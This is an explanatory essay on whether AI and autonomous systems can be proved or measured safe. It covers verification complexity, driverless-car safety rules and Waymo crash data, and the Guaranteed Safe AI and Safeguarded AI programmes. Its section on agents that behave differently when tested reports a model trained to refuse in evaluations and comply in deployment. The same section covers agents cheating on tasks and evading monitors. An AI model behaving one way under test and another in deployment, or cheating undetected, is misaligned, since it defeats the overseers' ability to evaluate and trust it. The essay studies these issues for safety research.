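*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several theorems suggesting that faster verification alone won't make it feasible to verify language models, which have billions of parameters. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of networks like those in ACAS Xu is NP-complete. Roughly, a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in a reasonable time. Yao (2025) obtained a closely related result, that deciding whether certain flexible policies meet a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete.

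Agarwal (2026) applied the same kind of reasoning to alignment, or whether an AI system behaves as people intend. Checking any non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for a network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers. For a system that can carry out any computation, the same check is undecidable, as in Jilk's theorem.

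The strongest result concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that verifying simple properties of one kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so any general method must, on some transformers, use an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer's description. This limit is proved, whereas experts only believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems. The result doesn't automatically carry over to real models, because the theorem covers simplified transformers. At each step, every attention unit in them takes information from exactly one earlier or later position in the text, while the units in real models blend information from many positions.

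All of these theorems are about the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, and particular problems can be much easier in practice. Verifying ACAS Xu, for example, belongs to an NP-complete class of problems but now takes minutes. Clever methods might make it similarly quick to verify some properties of much larger networks.

A bigger difficulty is that many of the properties people care about most have no formula. A verifier needs a precise set of inputs and a precise condition on the outputs. For the aircraft rule, both are inequalities between physical quantities. To prove that a language model behaves honestly, a developer would have to specify as inputs all conversations in which somebody sincerely asks for information, and no known formula picks these out from all possible sequences of words.

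The condition on the outputs is no easier to formalize. If "honest" means that every statement is true, the formula would have to contain the truth about every subject the model might discuss. If it means that the model states only what it believes, the formula would have to refer to the part of the network that represents its beliefs, and nobody knows of a reliable one. A developer could train a second network to detect lies and then try to prove that it never flags the model's statements. That theorem would be well defined, but a model could satisfy it by lying in ways the detector misses.

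Großmann makes a related objection to proving that a system follows human intentions. People cannot observe an intention directly, and if nobody specified it in advance, they can describe almost any bad result afterwards as unintended. Narrower requirements can be written as formulas, such as "The model never issues the command to delete a customer's account", but a gate can enforce that rule without a proof about the network.

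## Driverless cars: checking outcomes on the road

A proof about a kernel or a neural network shows that a system meets its specification, but people care about what happens afterwards. Jilk argues that for outcomes in the physical world, "attempts at validation are futile", because deriving the right rules from the outcomes would require a complete model of the world. Physics is incomplete, and even where physicists know the equations, small measurement errors can grow until a prediction is useless. An agent also deals with people, whom psychology and sociology predict much less well. Jilk concludes that nobody can guarantee that an agent will produce only good outcomes, and that even some confidence in its outcomes requires strong restrictions on what it can do and where it operates.

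Driverless cars are a good test of this argument because they share the road with people who speed, drive drunk and look at their phones, and nobody has a complete model of how such people behave. Engineers have tried to show that the cars are safe by proving theorems about driving rules and by counting crashes.

### A formula for the safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They aim for a car that never causes a crash. They don't aim for absolute safety, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They define "cause" by turning five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "do not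 hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly".

For one car following another in a single lane, the rules require a gap that is large enough for a reasonable worst case. The car in front, travelling at speed u, suddenly brakes at a rate B. The car behind, travelling at speed v, takes a time ρ to respond and may still be accelerating at a rate a until then. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b, which is gentler than B. The smallest safe gap is

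d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is the distance it covers while braking. The last term is the front car's own stopping distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with a response time of one second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Halving the response time reduces the gap to about 40 metres.

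The proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front is an induction over time:

1. Call a moment dangerous if the gap is smaller than d. The cars cannot collide without first reaching a dangerous moment.
2. When the danger begins, the gap is still just large enough for the worst case.
3. The rear car must then respond properly, which means accelerating at no more than a during the response time and braking at b or harder after that.
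4. Either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops without touching the front one. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe, and then the argument starts again.

The rule therefore always leaves the car an acceptable action, as Jilk's condition of viability requires. Checking compliance requires only the speeds, the gap and the agreed limits on braking and acceleration, not a prediction of what the other driver will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to lane changes and junctions, and prove that cars on a multi-lane road never collide if all of them comply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for the case of one car behind another, and derives program code from the model in a way that preserves the proof.

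### Crashes that are somebody else's fault

According to the theorem, a car that follows the rules and perceives its surroundings correctly will not be at fault in a crash, as the rules define fault. Other drivers can still run into it, and it can hit the car in front without being at fault. If the car in front strikes a bridge pillar and stops instantly, the following car in the example may need 81.5 metres to stop but have only 56.5.

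A larger value of B would protect against this. In the extreme case, the follower treats every car ahead as already stopped and keeps 81.5 metres away, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not then flow normally. They want regulators to choose the numbers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one. The theorem holds for any value of B, so it does not help a regulator estimate how many people would die at each value.

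Perception must be validated separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems, so that developers can test each on a manageable amount of recorded driving. If each system makes a dangerous mistake about once in 30,000 hours, and the mistakes are independent, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But thick fog or an unfamiliar object could make both systems fail together, in which case joint failures would be more frequent than this estimate.

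Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not need a complete model of the world because it makes assumptions about other drivers and guarantees something weaker than safety. Only experience can show whether a car that follows it would hurt fewer people than a human driver.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how large p could be before a clean record becomes surprising, set this chance to 5%:

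(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that n clean trials support a rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. If the office robot makes 1,000 deliveries without pressing the red button, the office can be 95% confident that the robot presses it on fewer than 0.3% of deliveries.

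In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3/n falls to that rate when n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If nobody died over those miles, the result would show only that the cars were no worse than the average driver. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

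Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought this approach was hopeless. They expected the public to demand a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, and they estimated that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of driving. Under the 3/n rule, the distance would be three times as long. They also said that the count would have to start again if "a single line of code" changed in the planning software.

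Another problem is that the miles that would justify putting driverless cars on the road have to come from driverless cars already on it. In practice, companies expand gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites work on this "confidence bootstrapping" by Bishop and co-authors, who consider it inevitable and offer a method for limiting the risk during the expansion, because the early claims may well be wrong.

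### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a taxi service with no driver in the car. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's distance. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash regardless of fault, so the comparison covers the crashes that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety leaves out.

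| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard calculation that treats the human rate as exact, which barely affects them because human drivers cover billions of miles.

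As Waymo's cars have driven more miles, rarer outcomes have become measurable. Kusano and colleagues (2023) found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles, enough to also draw conclusions about serious injuries and particular types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's later updates estimated a reduction in serious-injury crashes of 92% at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million.

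Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would only just count as evidence of a lower rate. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. The result for head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed is also inconclusive, with 9 for Waymo and 13 expected for human drivers. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

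Most of the research comes from Waymo itself, though it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data for others to check. One debatable step is the correction for the estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries are not corrected this way. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, so they are a fairly low standard for comparison.

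Insurance claims are another way to check outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures and covers every company that files reports. This method cannot measure crash rates, but its results are consistent with Waymo's.

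### Whether validation is futile

This evidence contradicts Jilk's word "futile". Waymo has shown, without a complete model of the world, that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. The cars drove among people on public streets, and researchers counted the injuries.

The paper's narrower claims hold up better. The cars were still in 183 crashes that injured someone, so nobody can guarantee only good outcomes. Jilk also allowed for some confidence about agents in restricted domains, and the taxis operate in one, since they keep to pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

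Counting failures also requires letting them happen, which becomes a bigger problem as the possible harm grows. Society can accept a few crashes while it learns the crash rate of a new kind of taxi, but this method can't work for a catastrophe that could happen only once, which is the kind of outcome Jilk had in mind. For this reason, supporters of "Guaranteed Safe AI" and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme still want to model the world formally. Even Waymo approves new software using tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and uses crash data only as a check afterwards.

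### When past trials are a poor guide

The 3/n rule assumes that future trials will have the same failure probability as past ones. This assumption is already doubtful for Waymo's record, which pools miles from many software releases. Waymo says it pools them because dividing the miles among the releases would leave too few for each. The pooled rate is a fair guide to the next release only if Waymo's tests reliably catch releases that are worse than their predecessors.

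Developers of language-model agents replace the underlying model every few months, and an agent's behaviour can also drift as it accumulates memories. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating such agents. Only 14 were mainly about whether the results stay valid over time, compared with 105 about behaviour in evaluations.

One advantage agents have over cars is that a developer can run thousands of simulated office tasks overnight and repeat them after every change. But the simulation has to be realistic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why that is hard to establish. A simulator might predict one driving program's crash rate perfectly and still be wrong about a new program's. The new program might occasionally make a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the old program never made that manoeuvre,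 nobody had reason to check whether the simulated drivers react to it as real drivers would. An office simulator could have the same gap if a new agent tries something that no earlier agent tried.

Conditions can change even if the software stays the same. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon start driving without a specialist behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that it was testing its system in a new model of car. Results from Phoenix are some evidence about Las Vegas, but the 3/n rule doesn't determine how strong that evidence is. The same problem arises when a company tests an agent on refund requests and then lets it handle legal complaints.

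An adversary can make the measured failure rate almost irrelevant. Suppose random trials show that an agent leaks a password in response to one email in a million. An office that receives only ordinary mail might never see a leak, but an attacker who discovers the right email can send it every day and get the password each time. Security therefore depends on how hard bad inputs are to find, which random trials don't measure.

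### Agents that behave differently when tested

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed that the cars polluted more on the road. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a theorem about this problem for AI agents. It assumes that evaluators see only a limited set of histories, that an agent can react to cues about whether it is being tested, and that two possible agents behave identically in the test but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, evaluators cannot determine from any evaluation of that kind which of the two agents they are examining.

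The proof is short because the last assumption contains most of the conclusion, so Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit and says behavioural tests are still informative. The examples show more clearly than the proof how misleading the statistics can be.

In the first, simulated agents cross a ten-by-ten grid with deadly lava tiles. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In "deployment" they are there only half the time, while the lava is just as deadly. One agent always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Each ran 100,000 times in each setting:

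| Agent | Failures in the test | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Eight failures in 100,000 runs would normally support a failure rate below about 0.015% with 95% confidence. That bound is correct for layouts with guardrails, but the failure rate in deployment is more than 3,000 times higher. The second agent could produce this pattern without intending to deceive, if it had merely learned to depend on guardrails.

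The second example uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. It did so every time on new questions when the announcements kept their original wording. With reworded announcements, it gave the intended answer in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of cases it gave neither answer. The model had evidently learned to react to particular phrases rather than to the general idea of being tested. The experiment shows that ordinary training can be used to build such a model deliberately, but it did not measure how often one arises by accident.

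Santos-Grueiro also derives that the probability of any given kind of action can differ between test and deployment by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information that an agent's observations give it about whether it is in a test. A cue that always gives the test away makes I about 0.69. Making tests more realistic lowers I and so narrows the possible gap. But for this limit to be below one in a thousand, I must be below 0.0000005, so realistic tests are much better at ruling out frequent misbehaviour than rare misbehaviour.

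Waymo's crash data avoid the problem because they come from deployment. A company can similarly check a random sample of an agent's real work afterwards, provided the agent cannot tell in advance which tasks are in the sample. The drawback is again that any harm has already happened by the time of the check.

### What a cheating rate measures

Testers can also count how often an agent cheats on its tasks. For example, a tester might run two agents through the same 25 scenarios, hundreds of times each, and find that the first cheats in 1% of runs and the second in 60%.

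With that many runs, chance cannot explain the difference, so a developer choosing an agent for similar tasks has good reason to prefer the first. The figures are less informative about other tasks, because repeating a scenario many times reveals little about what an agent would do in a different one. Even if an agent never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from the situations it would face, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule would still allow for cheating in up to about 11% of those situations. These scenarios were written to study cheating, so they are not a random sample, and the true rate in everyday work could be much lower or higher. The agents may also have recognised some scenarios as tests.

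Cheating is also harder to count than crashes. Waymo's cars have sensors that detect collisions, and the law requires the company to report them, but an agent that cheats skilfully may leave a record that looks like honest work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model reads the full record of each run to look for such behaviour. AISI checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, but warns that it may still miss some cases and that the reported figures are therefore lower bounds.

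## Guaranteed Safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Nobody can estimate how often a catastrophe will happen by counting past cases, so some researchers want proof that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone switches it on. The proof would have to cover what happens in the world as well as what the agent does. Jilk had called attempts at such proofs futile. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that they are the only path to general AI that people can control. Max Tegmark, a physicist, also co-wrote the research agenda that Jilk criticised for its language of certainty, and the newer paper uses that language much more freely.

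### Machines that run only proved programs

No machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to extend proof-carrying code from software to physical machines, with untrusted AI systems writing both the programs and the proofs. One proof checker they mention has only 300 lines of code. "Provably compliant hardware" would run only programs that carry a proof. Secure chips called "provable contracts" would control drones, laboratories and chip factories by checking a formal rule before a device acts. Other contracts would determine how people may change the rules, for example by a vote.

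In the main example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under the proposal, the design software would produce only designs it could prove safe for humans, the laboratory's DNA machine would not start without such a proof, and the drones would not take off without a proof of their own.

They don't expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Networks learn well because training can improve them in small steps, but once a network has found an algorithm, ordinary software could run it. Other AI tools would extract the algorithm and rewrite it as code with a proof. This avoids the difficulty of verifying large networks only if the extracted code is simpler than the original network.

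Tegmark and Omohundro justify the word "only" in their paper's title partly with Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems). By this theorem, a statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They add that computers have finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

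This is correct for a computer with a fixed memory and known rules, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to produce, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that such systems could exist but reply that people would have no trustworthy way of recognising them. The argument also covers only the computer, and whether a strand of DNA makes people ill depends on the people, so the axioms would have to describe them too.

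### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed a general framework for this kind of proof. Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell are among the paper's 17 authors. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense comes with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings;
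- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The formal definition uses policies like those in Jilk's model, but these can also choose actions at random. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because people often cannot justify one exact probability. The specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a range people have declared acceptable.

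Suppose the office will accept a 1% risk per year that its robot cuts the power to the servers. An electrician can say only that each press of the green button has at most a one in 100,000 chance of tripping the power. If someone proves that the robot presses green at most 500 times a year, and the model contains no other way for it to affect the power, then the yearly risk is at most 0.5%, which is within the office's limit. Unlike a rule about which buttons the robot may press, this proof limits the risk of a power cut itself. The guarantee fails if the electrician is wrong, or if the robot can cut the power in a way the model omits, such as by tripping over a cable.

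Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach, because the verifier is sound but incomplete, like the Linux verifier. It accepts a system only if it can establish the required bound, and rejects all others.

The definition even allows a verifier that runs forever and keeps narrowing its estimate. After an hour it might show that the probability of harm is below 2%, and after a day, below 0.01%. For some harmless systems the estimate would never become narrow enough, and people would have to leave them switched off.

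Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of building each component by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the scale runs from 0 to 5. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. At level 3, experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. An example would be a proof that the robot never sends the command "press red", whatever it perceives. Few requirements about outcomes hold in every possible world, so level 5 is mostly limited to rules about actions.

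People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest defining a set of actions a person might take, without assigning them probabilities, and proving that the specification holds for all of them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this for the driver in front, allowing for any braking up to an agreed limit.

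It is much less clear what the set should contain when a person reads advice from a chatbot. If it contains every conceivable reaction, it includes readers hurting themselves after any answer, so no chatbot can pass. If it is smaller, someone has to show that it still covers every way real readers react. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the framework, asked how anyone would construct a sound set of this kind for human psychology.

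### Screening orders for DNA

The DNA machine, which builds strands from a sequence of four chemical letters, is also one of the framework's examples. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins and to accept sequences that could benefit health. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. A "bioengineering agent" then verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

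The paper gives only this outline, but an example shows how the parts might work together. Suppose the limit is one in a million. A customer orders the gene for human insulin, which biologists have studied for decades, so the model can place the risk below the limit and the machine makes the strand. An order for part of the smallpox genome gets a high risk estimate, and the machine refuses it. Another customer orders a sequence unlike any that biologists have studied. Harm cannot be ruled out, so a conservative model might give an upper bound of perhaps one in ten, and the machine refuses this order too, even though the strand may be harmless.

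Caution therefore protects the guarantee but makes the machine less useful, particularly to researchers looking for new medicines. Testing sequences in advance would not solve the problem, because a strand of only 200 letters has 4^200, or about 10^120, possible sequences. A confident but wrong model would be worse, because if it estimated the risk of a new pathogen at one in ten million, the proof would succeed and the machine would make the strand.

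Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a more modest near-term goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. A gate could enforce this by comparing each order with a list. This check would need no model of the human body, but it would not recognise a new pathogen.

### Proofs about symbols and a landing on Mars

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* singles out Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques.

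Dickson objects that proofs concern systems of symbols, not the physical world, and illustrates this with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to search part of the lander's computer design for errors under every permitted input. The search did not cover the landing itself, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to programming, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of it.

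Dickson also argues that the gravest threats are too complex to model. In Dickson's view, predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need data on the body's initial state, which are lacking. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

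These comparisons set a higher standard than the framework does. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a rough model instead of a complete simulation, provided it errs on the side of caution. But a DNA machine using such a model of disease would reject most unfamiliar sequences, so the objection still counts if the machine has to be useful. They largely agree with Dickson about the starting data. They acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that researchers must infer from observation.

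Dickson also accused supporters of expecting failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñe replied that the framework relies on a quantified bound instead. This is true of the 2024 framework, but Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about making sure that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". A bound also does not answer the objection about symbols, because a proof that the risk is below one in 10,000 according to a model leaves out the risk that the model is wrong.

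Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to account for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this comes to 99.9% for a thousand steps but 37% for a million. The value of ε has to be estimated from observations of how well the model predicts, because nobody can prove it from the model itself. The guarantee therefore ultimately depends on the same general kind of evidence as Waymo's crash counts.

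They also argue that if an AI were dangerous because it could reliably carry out complicated plans, that would be evidence that accurate world models are possible, so people should be able to model the world well enough to control the AI. This inference is doubtful because an attacker only needs to predict the course of one plan and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover everything the system might do.

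Their remaining reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can build an accurate enough model, presumably nobody can ensure safety by other means either. Jilk could accept all of this, since it is a good reason to stop claiming that any method can ensure safety.

### Where the difficulty went

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on random inputs, and in *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes formal verification as a useful part of a portfolio. But Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework's supporters have not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they asked directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. Hatfield-Dodds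 also thinks that proving a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Moving a problem can still help if it becomes easier to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so people may be able to check a model of the world when they cannot check the agent. Engineers already have good models of electricity grids and know how to look for mistakes in them, so a proof based on one would move the difficulty to something they can inspect. Biologists have no comparable model of the effects of an arbitrary piece of DNA.

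Hatfield-Dodds also considers the parameters of large models impossible to reason about formally, both because there are so many and because computers round them. A theorem that treats them as exact real numbers may not hold for the program that runs. Omohundro agreed that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical, but replied that the proposal is to put a checker between the network and its actions, so that nobody has to verify the network.

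### What physics can guarantee

Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, complained of widespread misunderstanding about how physics and engineering models support guarantees. Replying to Dickson, Omohundro argued that people can design machines so that a proof is possible, as CSER had argued about software. Omohundro also disputed the claim that the sciences lack complete rules. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience. Chemical bonds involve energies below 10 electronvolts, while the known laws hold up to about 10^11 electronvolts.

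Another participant answered that knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to derive what happens. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not work out in practice how it freezes under pressure. Engineers use measurements to choose their approximations, and different problems need different approximations. A third participant defended Omohundro's view of the fundamental laws but probably agreed with the sceptics about formal verification.

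Physics is more helpful when it limits what any design can do. If a drone flies at no more than 20 metres per second and its battery lasts ten minutes, it cannot get more than 12 kilometres away in still air, whatever its software does. Calculating this limit doesn't require predicting where the drone will go. Toxicity has no similarly simple limit, because a tiny change in a molecule can make a harmless substance poisonous.

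Physical models could also extend proofs to cover some hardware vulnerabilities. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip in a pattern that changes bits in neighbouring rows. Proofs about software usually don't cover this attack because they assume that memory keeps its contents. Omohundro suggested modelling the chip's electromagnetic behaviour, identifying all dangerous access patterns, and translating programs into versions that provably avoid them.

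It is harder to prove that a program does no damage elsewhere than to prove facts about its own behaviour. One commenter thought the latter was feasible, but imagined a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every server the program might contact.

When asked whether the aim was to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said the goal was narrower, to protect software, cryptography, hardware and social mechanisms against attacks by AI. The questioner replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and regarded the period before all AI runs on proved infrastructure as the most dangerous.

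### The gatekeeper Britain planned to build

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that the agency compared these guarantees to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation. David Dalrymple, the Guaranteed Safe AI framework's first author, directed the programme.

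Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the original plan. ARIA's "gatekeeper" was to judge an agent together with a model of its surroundings, whereas the gatekeepers discussed earlier judge only code. For an electricity grid, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. People review every change.
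2. Developers train a neural network to control the grid, using methods that make it easier to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the risk stays below the limit under every plausible starting condition.
4. A small, formally verified checker examines the proof. If it is valid, people decide whether to use the controller.

One sample specification requires that the AI have at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A blackout that would have happened anyway would not count against the controller. A controller that does nothing satisfies this specification, so the programme also required its systems to perform better than existing ones.

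Dalrymple also described a gate that uses a world model. Before each action, a fast verifier has to show that a simple backup controller would still very probably be able to bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot show this in time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it will very probably succeed. This addresses the weakness in Melo and colleagues' filter, which judges each output without looking ahead.

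The plan was partly meant to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, which is close to Jilk's position. But Dalrymple looked for test cases that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", so that small measurement errors would not swamp the predictions. Jilk's argument is strongest in cases where such errors do swamp the predictions. Success with an electricity grid would have shown that the argument does not apply everywhere, but it would not have refuted the argument for a general AI dealing with the whole world.

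Dalrymple also had a political aim, a worldwide scientific consensus that would give rival developers a reason to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. In a simplified game-theoretic model, they could agree to this if the method made the world safe within about 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

### From power grids to secure software

ARIA had reserved £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that new AI models had repeatedly exceeded expectations, and that he now thought many of the required abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's money. It was already more likely than not that no team would win the award.

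The agency then dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. ARIA explains on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of providing powerful AI than general-purpose chat access. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA by then considered false. Existing projects could continue to their planned end. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

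Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and, in May 2026, published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. It centres on verified software and other artefacts, such as chip designs and control systems. The £18 million went to tools that let many AI agents write models and proofs together. Ammann writes that the direction changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

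These reasons are about pace and politics. ARIA did not report that its researchers had tried to model the world and failed, so the change of plan is not evidence for Jilk's argument about outcomes. But the programme will now test that argument less directly, because people can state many cybersecurity requirements in terms of the software itself, for example that nobody gets in without valid credentials, so they need less of a world model. ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each system.

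The new plan acknowledges some of the critics' concerns. Dickson had asked how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them rather than a different one, and Ammann lists this among the problems that still need work. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and audit.

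The programme still lists energy, transport and medical devices for later work, although it is due to end in 2027. Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent climate model does not contradict itself, but its forecasts can still be wrong.

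## What developers and laws claim about safety

ARIA's request for proofs under stated assumptions is more modest than the language of certainty that Jilk objected to in 2016. Jilk's examples are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's use of "guarantee" and "ensure" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Russell and colleagues' use of "ensure" and "prove" in their research agenda, and Yudkowsky's 2008 phrase "exact application of an exact art". Jilk argues that nobody can guarantee good outcomes, and that comparing every risk with perfect safety draws attention away from what people can control.

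Single words quoted out of context don't show what a writer was claiming, and at least one of the groups Jilk had in mind had already denied promising certainty.

### What MIRI meant by "provable"

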